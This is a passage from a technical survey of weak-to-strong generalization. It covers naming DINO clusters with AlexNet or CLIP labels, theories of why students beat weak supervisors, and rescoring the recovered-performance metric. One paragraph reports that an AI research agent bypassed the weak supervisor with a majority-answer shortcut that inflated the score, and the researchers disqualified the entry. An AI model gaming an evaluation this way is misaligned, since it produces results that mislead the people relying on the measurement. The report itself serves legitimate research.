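Voting corrects AlexNet's mistakes only if correct labels outnumber them within a cluster, so it is least reliable when the mistakes follow the same visual features as the clusters. Suppose AlexNet labels cranes on dry land correctly but labels most cranes in water "heron", and DINO's features put the cranes in water in their own cluster. Most of the votes in that cluster will be wrong, and adding more images of the same kind will not help, even if AlexNet's overall accuracy on cranes is 57%.

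Very poor supervisors cause a similar problem. On the images with altered contrast, where AlexNet was 9.2% accurate, a pure cluster of 40 images would get fewer than 4 correct votes on average. These could win only if the other 36 or so votes were spread very widely across classes, but a network this inaccurate probably predicts a few classes far too often.

### How much information the names require

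There are 1,000! ways to pair 1,000 clusters with 1,000 names, so specifying one of them takes log2(1,000!) bits, which is about 8,530 bits in total or 8.5 bits per cluster. Allowing clusters to share names raises the total only to about 9,970 bits.

A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most log2(1,000), or about 9.97 bits, so 40,000 labels carry at most about 399,000 bits. Pairing clusters with class names requires about 2% of that, and best-match scoring takes this information from the true labels.

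AlexNet's labels carry less than the maximum information because many are wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, each label would provide about 4.7 bits about the image's true class, or 186,000 bits in total. If the mistakes were concentrated on similar classes, the labels would provide more information, because the label "crane" would also suggest that the image might be a heron. Either way, the labels carry at least 20 times as much information as is needed to name the clusters.

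This comparison shows that AlexNet's labels contain more than enough information to name the clusters, but not that the students used them only for that. A student could use the rest of the information to improve the boundaries between classes, or learn AlexNet's mistakes from it. The calculation also assumes that suitable clusters already exist. The features and the clustering algorithm have to provide this grouping, which supplies nearly all the information needed to classify the images.

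The number of bits also doesn't translate directly into a number of labels. Forty labels for the same pure cluster mostly repeat one name. One correct label per cluster would name 1,000 pure clusters, but someone labelling images at random would have to label about 7,500 on average before every cluster had one.

In mixed clusters, a single true label is less reliable than many weak ones. If 60% of the images in a cluster are herons, the true label of one random image gives the right name 60% of the time. Using 40 AlexNet labels gives the right name about 92% of the time, even in the hard case where all the other images are cranes.

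### What a few true labels achieve

In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*, Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022) measured how accurate DINO's features are with very few true labels. They kept the networks frozen and trained a linear probe, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The results for 1, 2 and 5 labels per class are averages over three random selections of labelled images.

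| True labels per class | Total labels | DINO ViT-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 41.8% | 45.8% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| About 13 | About 13,000 | 67.0% | 70.0% |

With 5,000 true labels, ViT-B/8 is about as accurate as the student that Burns and colleagues trained on 40,000 AlexNet labels, which reached 64.2% accuracy. About 22,600 of those 40,000 labels were probably correct, so the wrong labels greatly reduced the value of the correct ones. The comparison is approximate because the two teams trained their probes differently and used different labelled images. Jeon and colleagues' improved student reached 66.8%, which would correspond to between 5 and 13 true labels per class.

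For ResNet-50, AlexNet's labels may have been worth more. Assran and colleagues give no result for DINO ResNet-50, but they list two other self-supervised ResNet-50s that reached 55.0% and 57.9% with about 13 true labels per class. The DINO ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels. If DINO ResNet-50 performs like the other two, it would need more than 13 true labels per class to match that.

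One true label per class is enough to name 1,000 pure clusters, but a probe trained on ViT-B/16 features with that many labels reaches only 41.8% accuracy. The same network's clusters reach 58.4% with best-match names, which is between the probe's results for 2 and 5 labels per class. The difference probably comes from the unlabelled images. Clustering uses the way thousands of images group together, which provides information about how much herons vary that a probe can't get from one labelled photograph. However, the clusters have an advantage because all the true labels were used to choose their names.

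A few labels are enough only if the features already group the classes well. A probe trained on many labels can do well even when they don't, as with MAE, a self-supervised method that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. With all 1.28 million ImageNet labels, a probe on MAE's ViT-H/14 reached 76.6%, almost the same as the 77.0% for DINO's much smaller ViT-S/16. With 5 labels per class, MAE reached 32.8% and DINO 58.5%. MAE's features can separate the classes, but a classifier needs many labels to find the right boundaries. For a student with features like these, weak labels would help find those boundaries as well as name the classes.

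### Naming clusters with CLIP

Clusters can be named using text, without any labels. *What's in a Name?* (2023) uses a vision-language model such as CLIP to match each image in a cluster to the closest name in a large dictionary. The most common match becomes the first estimate of the cluster's name. *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2023) instead adds up each name's CLIP similarity scores across the images, counting only the five best names for each image. A name that ranks second for most images can therefore beat one that ranks first for a few.

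CLIP could name DINO's clusters without AlexNet if its zero-shot predictions for the images in each cluster were counted as votes. On a pure cluster of 40 images, CLIP's ViT-B/16 would give about 27 correct votes if its accuracy matched its ImageNet average of 68.6%. DINO's features would determine the clusters, and CLIP would supply only their names. The result would still rely on the captions CLIP learned from, but it would use much less of CLIP's knowledge than classifying each image with CLIP.

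CLIP's votes fail for the same reason as AlexNet's. A misleading text vector, like the one for "crane", lowers the right name's score on every image in the cluster, so counting more images will not correct the name. This will likely be a problem on datasets such as EuroSAT.

### Matching clusters to words without paired data

Clusters can sometimes be named without captions or image labels. Cats look more like dogs than like aeroplanes, and the words "cat" and "dog" also tend to have similar vectors in a language model. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used such similarities to match images to words with a vision model and a language model, neither of which had learned from image-text pairs.

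Let x_i be the mean feature vector of cluster i and y_k the text vector of class k. The method looks for the pairing π that minimises

Σ_i Σ_j ( ‖x_i − x_j‖ − ‖y_π(i) − y_π(j)‖ )²

The sum is low when clusters that are close together get names that are also close together. Image vectors and text vectors do not need to share a space, because the formula only compares distances between image vectors with distances between text vectors.

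This problem is much harder than the one the Hungarian algorithm solves, because the value of each name depends on all the others. In a confusion matrix, by contrast, calling cluster 1 "heron" gets 25 images right whatever the other clusters are called. Some pairings are also almost impossible to tell apart. For example, if every other class is as far from cats as it is from dogs, swapping their names leaves the sum unchanged.

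Schnaus and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. They grouped the images with k-means and named the groups using text vectors. The best of six combinations of models used DINOv2 for images and reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for random names. The other five reached 27% to 45%. Without labels, a user would not know which combination to choose, so the 51.1% is somewhat optimistic.

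One of these experiments measured how much accuracy depends on the names. Clusters from DeiT, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 84.6% when the researchers used the true labels to match them with classes, but only 45.4% when the names came from the geometry. Only about half of the clusters got the right name, so a best-match score would have hidden most of the classifier's errors.

Impure clusters also make the names harder to find, because misplaced images shift a cluster's mean. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced the clusters with true class means, the best combination of models matched all ten names correctly. Better clusters should therefore improve the naming as well as the grouping in this method.

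The solver is far too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It found provably optimal pairings for up to 40 classes, but with 100 it could not come close to proving a pairing optimal. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from 40 to 1,000 would take roughly 10 million times as long.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoWarP, a newer method that avoids matching all the classes directly. It starts with a collection of images and a collection of captions that describe none of those images. It groups each collection into 30 clusters, matches the clusters by their geometry, and repeats this with different samples to get a rough alignment. It then alternates between pairing individual images with captions and rotating one space to fit the other. The resulting map from image features to text vectors can be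 used to classify images from class names, as CLIP does.

Averaged over several pairs of models, GeoWarP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.4%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 26.5% of images, compared with 5% for random guessing. The map captures broad similarities but is far too coarse to replace AlexNet's labels.

Combining several networks makes matching images to text more reliable. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that aligning one image network with one text network failed in 68 of 105 attempts. Failure meant that, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above an image's true caption. When they merged the features of seven image networks and of three text networks before aligning the two sides, none of the 105 cases failed. Average accuracy on ten classification datasets, including ImageNet,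 rose from 10.9% to 19.6%.

Bad alignments are also hard to detect, because the quantity that the method maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest checking whether alignments of other pairs of networks produce the same matches. This check detected failures on their main dataset without using any true image-caption pairs.

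## Whether weak labels choose a distinction or help correct errors

AlexNet's labels contain far more information than is needed to name DINO's clusters, so naming them could be nearly all the labels did. According to the selection claim, which generalizes this idea, frozen features already separate the images in several ways, and weak labels only indicate which separation the task requires. The student would then be as accurate as that separation, regardless of the supervisor's accuracy. Other theories attribute the same gains to wrong labels being corrected by their neighbours, or to random mistakes averaging out.

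### Choosing between shape and colour

Suppose a set of pictures shows round and square objects in red and blue, with all four combinations equally common. The features separate the pictures perfectly by shape and by colour, and the task is to classify shape. The student can choose between only two classifiers, one for each property, and picks the one that agrees with more of the weak labels. The supervisor is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to colour, so its labels agree with colour 50% of the time.

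Give each picture a score of +1 if its weak label agrees with shape but not colour, −1 if it agrees with colour but not shape, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the student picks colour only if the average score is zero or lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent, bounded numbers strays far from its expected value. For n scores with an expected value of δ, it gives

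P(average ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−nδ²/2)

With 1,000 labels, the limit is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The true probability is much lower, about 3 in a million by the usual normal approximation. Even 100 labels would lead to the wrong choice only about 8% of the time.

Once the student has chosen shape, its accuracy no longer depends on the supervisor's. If the shape classifier were right for 95% of pictures instead of all of them, the student would score 95% whether the supervisor's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and extra labels would not improve its score. Adding more wrong classifiers makes little difference. Even with a million of them, each agreeing with half the weak labels, about 3,800 labels would keep the risk of choosing any of them below 0.7%.

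All this assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to colour. Suppose a different supervisor is right on every picture where shape and colour point to the same class, but on only 20% of the others. Its overall accuracy is also 60%, but its labels agree with colour 90% of the time, so the student will choose colour and classify shape no better than chance. The student will choose shape only if the supervisor is right on more than half of the pictures where shape and colour disagree, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether that condition is met.

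Unlike this student, a linear probe can place its boundaries anywhere the features allow, including where they reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. So for DINO, the selection claim means that the probe behaves roughly as if it were choosing from a short list.

### Evidence that features need a selector

The clustering results showed that the same images can often be grouped in several reasonable ways. House numbers can be grouped by digit or by colour and font, and CIFAR-100 pictures by narrow or broad class. The images alone don't show which grouping a user wants. Text can also supply that information. In the toy case, giving CLIP the names "round" and "square" instead of "red" and "blue" would make it group by shape rather than colour, without any labels.

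ImageNet needs less selection than these datasets, because DINO's clusters already match many of its classes. Most of what remains is to name them.

Some of the best evidence that weak labels choose a distinction comes from language models. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples into a prompt instead of finetuning the student on the full set. For the largest students, this worked about as well as finetuning, and sometimes better. Five labels, some possibly wrong, can do little more than indicate the task. But prompts with correct labels worked better, so the mistakes in the weak labels hurt performance somewhat.

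Another experiment made the task more prominent in the student without giving it any task labels. The task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people preferred. Before the weak-label training, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without seeing the preferences. This raised PGR by about 10–20%, even though the strong ceiling model got the same extra training. The replies may have leaked some information, since people or stronger models had written some of them.

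### A formal model of selection

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of language-model training that comes close to the selection claim. It treats a language model's answers as a mixture of several hidden "concepts", each with its own way of answering. The pretrained model and an ideal version adapted to the task contain the same concepts and differ only in how much weight each one gets. In principle, then, weak labels only need to change the weights on the concepts.

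One method they analyse, label refinement, shows the pretrained model some weakly labelled examples and has it produce new labels. The probability of a new label y for input x is

Σ_k p(y|x, k) q̂(k|x)

where p(y|x, k) is the probability of y under concept k, and q̂(k|x) is the weight the model gives that concept after seeing the examples. Unless the examples rule out every wrong concept, some new labels will come from the wrong ones. If colour kept a weight of 10% in the toy case, one new label in ten would follow colour. Half of those would be wrong by chance, so 5% of the new labels would be wrong.

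Ordinary training on weak labels has a different problem. Even in a model where selecting among concepts would be enough, training changes what each concept predicts as well as how much weight it gets, so the supervisor's systematic mistakes become part of the concepts. Somerstep and colleagues show that in their regression examples, some of this error remains however much data the student receives. They describe a procedure that avoids both problems, but consider it too idealised for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

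### Correcting labels among neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the student's gains without assuming a list of ready-made classifiers. Suppose AlexNet labels a heron "crane" but correctly labels most of the similar photographs as herons. A student that tends to give similar images the same label can't copy this mistake without also getting many of those photographs wrong. It therefore fits the weak labels best by labelling this heron correctly too.

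This works only if wrongly labelled images have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call the condition expansion and measure it with a number c. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled images in a class that the student also classifies correctly. If the group contains half of the class's correctly labelled images, its neighbours must include more than c/2 of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, they prove that within each class

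student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. Without expansion, the last term would simply be α. If c is above 2/3, the term becomes negative, and the student must be more accurate than its disagreement with the weak labels suggests. The full theorem adds a penalty for places where the student treats neighbours differently, and a further version allows students that are consistent only on average.

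They tested the theory on film reviews. A crude rule labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and left it unlabelled if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from a language model. Two reviews counted as neighbours if one was a paraphrase of the other.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
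|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Highest student error the theory allows | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews and none on positive ones, as the theory predicts. The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the formula above. Among reviews the rule had not labelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. The theory covers this effect too, by relating unlabelled reviews to labelled neighbours. However, this is a single test on text, and the measured values are estimates because computing c exactly is infeasible.

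Expansion closely resembles the assumption behind clustering. TEMI puts neighbouring images in the same cluster, and the student in this theory gives them the same label. If neighbourhoods were separate clusters and the student had to give each cluster a single label, it would fit the weak labels best by choosing the most common one in each cluster. In this extreme case, naming a cluster by vote and correcting its wrong labels are the same operation.

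The correction theory generally requires less structure in the data than clustering does. A class can spread over many overlapping neighbourhoods without forming a cluster that an algorithm could find. Good weak-to-strong results therefore don't prove that clustering would have worked.

The theory may not cover all of ImageNet, because it assumes that fewer than half of the weak labels in each class are wrong. AlexNet mislabels 43% of images overall, so it probably mislabels at least half the images in many classes. Naming clusters by vote can still work at that error rate if the wrong labels are spread over many classes.

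### Averaging out mistakes the models don't share

A supervisor trained on a different sample of labelled images would make somewhat different mistakes. The part of its error that depends on the sample is called variance. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a student can reduce this variance when the student and supervisor rely on different features.

They give the example of recognising a car's make. A supervisor that uses the car's overall design may learn some accidental associations from its training labels, which lead to mistakes. If the student uses the logo instead, these mistakes appear almost random with respect to the logo, and they average out with enough weak labels. If the student also uses the design, it can learn the same mistakes.

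Their theorem covers linear regression on frozen features. Let d_w and d_s be the number of independent directions in the supervisor's and student's features, o the overlap between the two sets of directions, and N the number of weak labels. If the supervisor had plenty of training data, the ratio of the student's variance to the supervisor's is about

[ o + (d_s/N)(d_w − o) ] / d_w

In the simulations, the supervisor has 200 directions and the student has 100. If they share 10 directions and the student trains on 2,000 weak labels, the formula puts the student's variance at about 10% of the supervisor's. If they share 90, it is 48%. Unlimited weak labels would lower these figures only to 5% and 45%, because the student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the shared directions.

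Dong and colleagues also tested the theory on estimating people's ages from photos of their faces. The student was a linear model on CLIP features, and the supervisors used ResNets of several sizes. PGR, calculated from squared errors, tended to be higher when the supervisor's features overlapped less with CLIP's. It also rose when the researchers added random noise to the training labels, as it should if the student's advantage comes from averaging out noise.

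The theory probably explains only a small part of the AlexNet result. It assumes that both models' features can represent the task almost perfectly, so that noise causes most of the error. But AlexNet trained on over a million labelled images, so its mistakes probably come mainly from the limits of its features. In the simulations, students sometimes failed to beat their supervisors when noise was low.

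### Gains without pretrained features

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer has random, fixed weights, so only the output layer learns. The student is stronger only because it has many more random units. Selection, by contrast, seems to require good pretraining, because the student's features must already contain the right distinction.

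The supervisor is as accurate as its limited number of units allows. The student starts with output weights of zero and learns from the supervisor's outputs. Gradient descent fits the dominant patterns in the features first and the minor ones later. In the cases Medvedev and colleagues study, the target depends mainly on the dominant patterns, while much of the supervisor's error lies in the minor ones. Stopping training early therefore keeps most of the useful signal and leaves out much of the error. The student loses this advantage if it trains until it fully fits the supervisor's outputs.

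The gains can be large. In simulations with up to 256 units for the supervisor and 16,384 for the student, the student's lowest loss was about 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the supervisor's loss. A supervisor loss of 0.1 would give a student loss of about 0.017. However, the student's loss can't fall below the order of L², so a student can't become excellent if its supervisor is very poor.

This result shows that weak-to-strong gains don't always reveal knowledge from pretraining, but the features must still suit the task. Random features favour simple functions, and the proofs use simple targets such as low-degree polynomials. A task that depended on minor patterns would not benefit from early stopping in the same way, because the order in which training picks up patterns partly determines which ones the model learns.

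It is also hard to know when to stop training if there are no true labels. Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with true labels gave a PGR on their language tasks 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing it with weak labels.

### Random mistakes and mistakes the student can copy

In all of these theories, some mistakes do more damage than others. Burns and colleagues tested this on features that a GPT-4-family model produced for SciQ science questions. Their supervisors were linear probes that used only the first k features, while the student was a probe that used all of them, so it could reproduce any of the supervisors exactly.

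1. When the weak labels came from such a supervisor, the student barely improved on it. It agreed with the weak labels much more often than they were correct, so it was copying mistakes.
2. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were equally inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
3. When they took a supervisor with 300 features and randomly flipped some of its labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the random mistakes but kept the supervisor's own.

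A second group of tests compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a real supervisor. The other five had mistakes on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, and those where it was most confidently correct. Student accuracy varied widely across the six sets. Students learned the mistakes on the longest questions especially quickly because length is an easy pattern.

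The most extreme test added the weak label to each question as a stated opinion, so that copying it was trivial. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% when training included the confidence term.

In the selection view, random mistakes are harmless because they favour no particular distinction, while mistakes that are easy to copy may lead the student to select the wrong one. But selection from a short list is hard to reconcile with the third experiment above, in which the student learned the 300-feature supervisor's particular boundary. This suggests that probes can learn detailed mistakes from labels as well as a general distinction.

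### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If the kind of mistake matters this much, a less accurate supervisor can be the better one to learn from. In the toy case, a supervisor could be right on every picture where shape and colour indicate the same class and on 40% of the rest. It would be 70% accurate, but its labels would lead the student to choose colour. The supervisor that is 60% accurate and makes random mistakes would be more useful.

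Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this point for students that are linear in their labels, such as a regression probe on frozen features. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. In the simplest case,

student's error = A + representable part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error the student would have with true labels, and all errors are average squared errors. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies inside or outside what the student can represent.

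It isn't always possible to tell from unlabelled images which situation applies. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical images, supervisor predictions and students, but different true answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. The best weighting of the two supervisors also reverses.

Given this result, RAVEN's way of weighting supervisors can work only if agreement with the student indicates a better supervisor. A modest number of true labels can settle whether it does, because choosing weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 quantities, however many features the student has. For RAVEN's three AlexNets, that would be two quantities, if the theory applied to them.

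Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic, and their theory uses squared error, while the DINO probes are classifiers trained with a different loss. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were structured and 0.70 when they were not. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ this much.

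### Predictions and tests

The table summarises what the main accounts imply for the student when one part of the experiment changes.

| Change | Selection | Correction among neighbours | Averaging out variance | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weak labels | Helps until the right separation wins, then stops | Helps fit the shared pattern, but leaves groups of similar mistakes | Reduces only the error in features the models don't share | The theory assumes unlimited labels |
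| More accurate supervisor | No effect once the right separation wins | Fewer mistakes to correct | Helps if the supervisor's variance falls | Student's loss can fall faster than the supervisor's |
| Mistakes that follow the student's features | May select the wrong separation | Remain if they have few correctly labelled neighbours | The student inherits them | The student copies those in dominant patterns |
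| Better student features | Accuracy rises with that of the chosen separation | Helps if neighbours share a class more often | Helps if fewer features are relevant or fewer overlap | Helps if the task matches the dominant patterns |

The evidence on supervisor accuracy is mixed. In the five-supervisor test on Clipart, student accuracy changed little from one supervisor to another, which is consistent with weak labels choosing a distinction. But those students had started from class names, and the DINO students' accuracy mostly followed that of their supervisors.

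The simple version of the claim clearly fails on Camelyon17, the set of tissue images. A probe trained on DINO's features with true labels reaches a ceiling of 97.9% accuracy. If the 66.9% accurate supervisor had made random mistakes, a student with enough labels should have come close to that ceiling, but it reached only 67.8%. So either the supervisor's mistakes must have followed some other pattern in DINO's features, or the probe must have fitted them in some other way.

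On ImageNet, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 raised the accuracy of probes trained on true labels by 11.2 points, but raised the accuracy of students trained on AlexNet's labels by only 3.5. If AlexNet's labels had only selected a separation that both kinds of training could use, the gains should have been similar. The larger network's advantage apparently lies in details that the students could not learn from AlexNet's inaccurate labels, although the two students also trained for different numbers of passes over the data.

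Agreement between student and supervisor is another test. In the toy case, a student that selects shape agrees with 60% of the weak labels, which equals the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that agreement on their language, chess and preference tasks was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that students copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. With the confidence term, a few students agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on, as would a student that only selects a distinction. The published ImageNet results don't include agreement, though it would be easy to measure.

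The effect of the number of weak labels is also largely untested on ImageNet. In the age-estimation experiment, each increase in weak labels helped less than the one before, which is consistent with both selection and averaging. Training DINO probes on 5,000, 10,000 and 40,000 AlexNet labels would show whether accuracy levels off early.

The most informative experiment would replace AlexNet's labels with true labels changed at random until only 56.6% were correct. The images, features and error rate would stay the same. If the ViT-B/8 student then scored well above 64.2%, that would show that the kind of mistakes AlexNet makes, and not just their number, limits the student's accuracy.

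## Rescoring recovered performance from a label-free starting point

Published accuracies are enough to roughly correct PGR without new training. When a method that uses no weak labels is more accurate than the weak supervisor, the corrected score measures the student's gain over that method's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study by Wen and colleagues, describes a case where the usual starting point was misleading. AI agents were searching for training methods that raise PGR. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model always to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified this entry. The shortcut could not have been detected from a high PGR, because the formula uses only accuracies.

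### The formula and its results

Let S be the student's accuracy and C the strong ceiling. The label-free floor F is the weak supervisor's accuracy or the label-free baseline's, whichever is higher. Then

rescored PGR = (S − F) / (C − F) = 1 − (C − S) / (C − F)

The second form shows that a higher floor lowers the score, because the student's distance from the ceiling, C − S, stays the same while the distance from floor to ceiling shrinks. The score reaches zero when the floor equals the student's accuracy. For the two students trained on AlexNet's labels, that accuracy is 60.7% (ResNet-50) and 64.2% (ViT-B/8).

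No published paper appears to use this formula, so the values below are new calculations. They combine accuracies from separate papers.

| Student | Floor | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet, 56.6% | 4.1 / 7.1 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50, 59.6% | 1.1 / 4.1 | 27% |
| ViT-B/8 | AlexNet, 56.6% | 7.6 / 18.3 | 42% |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO ViT-B/16 clusters, best match, 58.4% | 5.8 / 16.5 | 35% |
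| ViT-B/8 | Hypothetical clusters, 60% | 4.2 / 14.9 | 28% |
| ViT-B/8 | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, 68.6% | −4.4 / 6.3 | −70% |

With CLIP as the floor, the ResNet-50 student loses more than half its score and the ViT-B/8 student falls far below zero. However, these scores are sensitive to small changes in the floor. Floors less than 2 points lower, at 58.2% and 66.7%, would give about 45% and −30%. Prompt wording alone could make that much difference, since Radford and colleagues found that averaging over 80 prompts added 3.5 points to CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. If both CLIP models lost the full 3.5 points, the ViT-B/8 student would score −9%. CLIP's ResNet-50 would drop just below AlexNet, so AlexNet would again be the floor for the ResNet-50 student, whose score would return to its original 58%.

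Scores also vary between students. Jeon and colleagues' versions would score roughly 55% with ResNet-50 and −31% with ViT-B/8 against the CLIP floors in the table. Their ViT-B/8 student trained with the confidence term would score about −6%, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

The score of −70% is so low mainly because the floor is close to the ceiling. Raising the floor to 72% would lower the score to −269%. The score doesn't measure how much performance AlexNet's labels destroyed, because the DINO student never had CLIP's classifier to lose. If the floor is above the ceiling, as with CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 76.2%, the score has no sensible meaning. Ordinary PGR has the same weakness, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the supervisor scores above the ceiling. This happened on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence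 completion, where the weak model scored 89.4% and the strong ceiling was 89.1%.

A more stable alternative is to keep the formula unchanged and report the baseline's own PGR beside the student's. Wen and colleagues did this for language models, scoring zero-shot prompting and an unsupervised method on the same scale as training on weak labels. On ImageNet, CLIP's ResNet-50 would have a PGR of 42% beside the student's 58%, and CLIP's ViT-B/16 would have 66% beside the student's 42%. If P is the student's PGR and P_b the baseline's, the rescored value is (P − P_b) / (1 − P_b), so readers can calculate it from the two PGRs. Reporting both PGRs also avoids the huge negative scores that rescoring can produce.

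### Raising the ceiling

The 74.9% ceiling for ViT-B/8 comes from a probe trained on 40,000 true labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They trained probes on the full ImageNet training set, which is 32 times as large as the students' training set, and got 80.1% with ViT-B/8 and 75.3% with ResNet-50.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
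|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with 40,000 true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Ceiling with the full training set | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| Original PGR, lower ceiling | 58% | 42% |
| Original PGR, higher ceiling | 22% | 32% |
| PGR rescored with CLIP, lower ceiling | 27% | −70% |
| PGR rescored with CLIP, higher ceiling | 7% | −38% |

The higher ceilings reverse the order of the two students. ResNet-50 had the better PGR only because a shortage of labels had lowered its ceiling by almost 12 points, compared with 5 for ViT-B/8. Some of that difference may come from training methods. Caron and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data with random crops and flips, and tried several learning rates for each network. For their larger transformers, they also gave the probe two summaries of each image instead of one, though this added only 0.2 points with ViT-B/16.

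Both ceilings are valid. The lower one is the accuracy that correct labels would have achieved on the same 40,000 images, so it is the right comparison for the quality of AlexNet's labels. The higher one is closer to what the features can support, though it also depends on the amount of labeled data. In a separate test with DINO's ViT-S/16, a classifier on frozen features reached 64.5% with 1% of ImageNet's labels and 72.2% with 10%.

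The full training set is also where AlexNet got its own labels. Anyone who had those labels could have trained DINO on them directly and skipped AlexNet. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong and colleagues propose a score for this choice, the outperforming ratio:

OPR = error of the strong model trained on the labelled set / error of the student

Both errors are measured above the lowest possible error. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the labelled set works better. Using plain error rates instead, the ratio is 19.9 / 35.8, or 0.56, for ViT-B/8 and 0.63 for ResNet-50. The experiment therefore makes little sense as a practical way to build an ImageNet classifier. Its purpose is to simulate a task for which nobody can supply reliable labels, so training directly on such labels would be impossible.

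OPR is the published metric most similar to the rescored PGR, since it also compares the student with an alternative to weak supervision. But that alternative uses true labels, so OPR doesn't measure how well the features work without them.

### What a floor from another model can show

Burns and colleagues proposed PGR as a measure of outcome, and it needs rescoring only when it is used to judge what the labels contributed.

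A floor taken from CLIP is poorly suited to that purpose because the result depends on which CLIP model is used, even when DINO and AlexNet's labels stay the same. The CLIP ResNet-50 that Radford and colleagues trained on only 15 million captioned images scored 31.3%. Using it would return the floor to AlexNet's accuracy, and the ResNet-50 student would keep its recovered performance of 58%. With the full CLIP ResNet-50, the same student's recovered performance is 27%.

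The CLIP-based scores instead address the practical question of whether training DINO on AlexNet's labels gave a better classifier than CLIP could build from class names. It did for ResNet-50, by about a point, but not for ViT-B/8. Measuring what the labels added to DINO requires a floor based on DINO's own features.

### Prompting the student itself

Burns and colleagues had baselines of this kind for their language models, which can be prompted before any weak-label training. On seven of the 22 language tasks, they compared finetuning to two alternatives: zero-shot prompts and prompts containing five correctly labelled examples. The seven tasks covered science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and ethical judgements. In each prompt, they described the task and asked the model to respond with, for example, 1 if an answer was correct and 0 if it was not, so guessing would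 score 50%.

Prompting worked well for the largest models, so Burns and colleagues concluded that the knowledge needed for many of the tasks is fairly easy to elicit from them. They call the comparison an important reference for their weak-to-strong results, but they did not change the starting point of PGR. Their prompting results are averages plotted as curves, so individual tasks can't be rescored exactly.

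They also suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, rescoring from a prompted baseline would make weak labels look less useful than they would be for abilities absent from the pretraining data.

Weak labels still seem to have helped. Even for the largest students, finetuning on the full set of weak labels with the confidence term generally beat prompting with five weakly labelled examples. Five examples are enough to convey the task, so part of the gain must have come from the additional labels, the confidence term or both.

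The chess results come closest to a true rescoring because the baseline and the student are the same model. If a student solved fewer puzzles after weak-label training than before, but still more than its supervisor, its PGR would be positive and its rescored PGR negative. Unlike with CLIP and DINO, a negative value here means that training made the model worse at the task.

A single average can also hide where the gains are. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. Accuracy over the whole test set rose above the zero-shot level, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher it stayed the same or fell slightly. A rescored PGR for the whole set would have been positive despite the lack of improvement on hard puzzles.

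### Overlapping contributions

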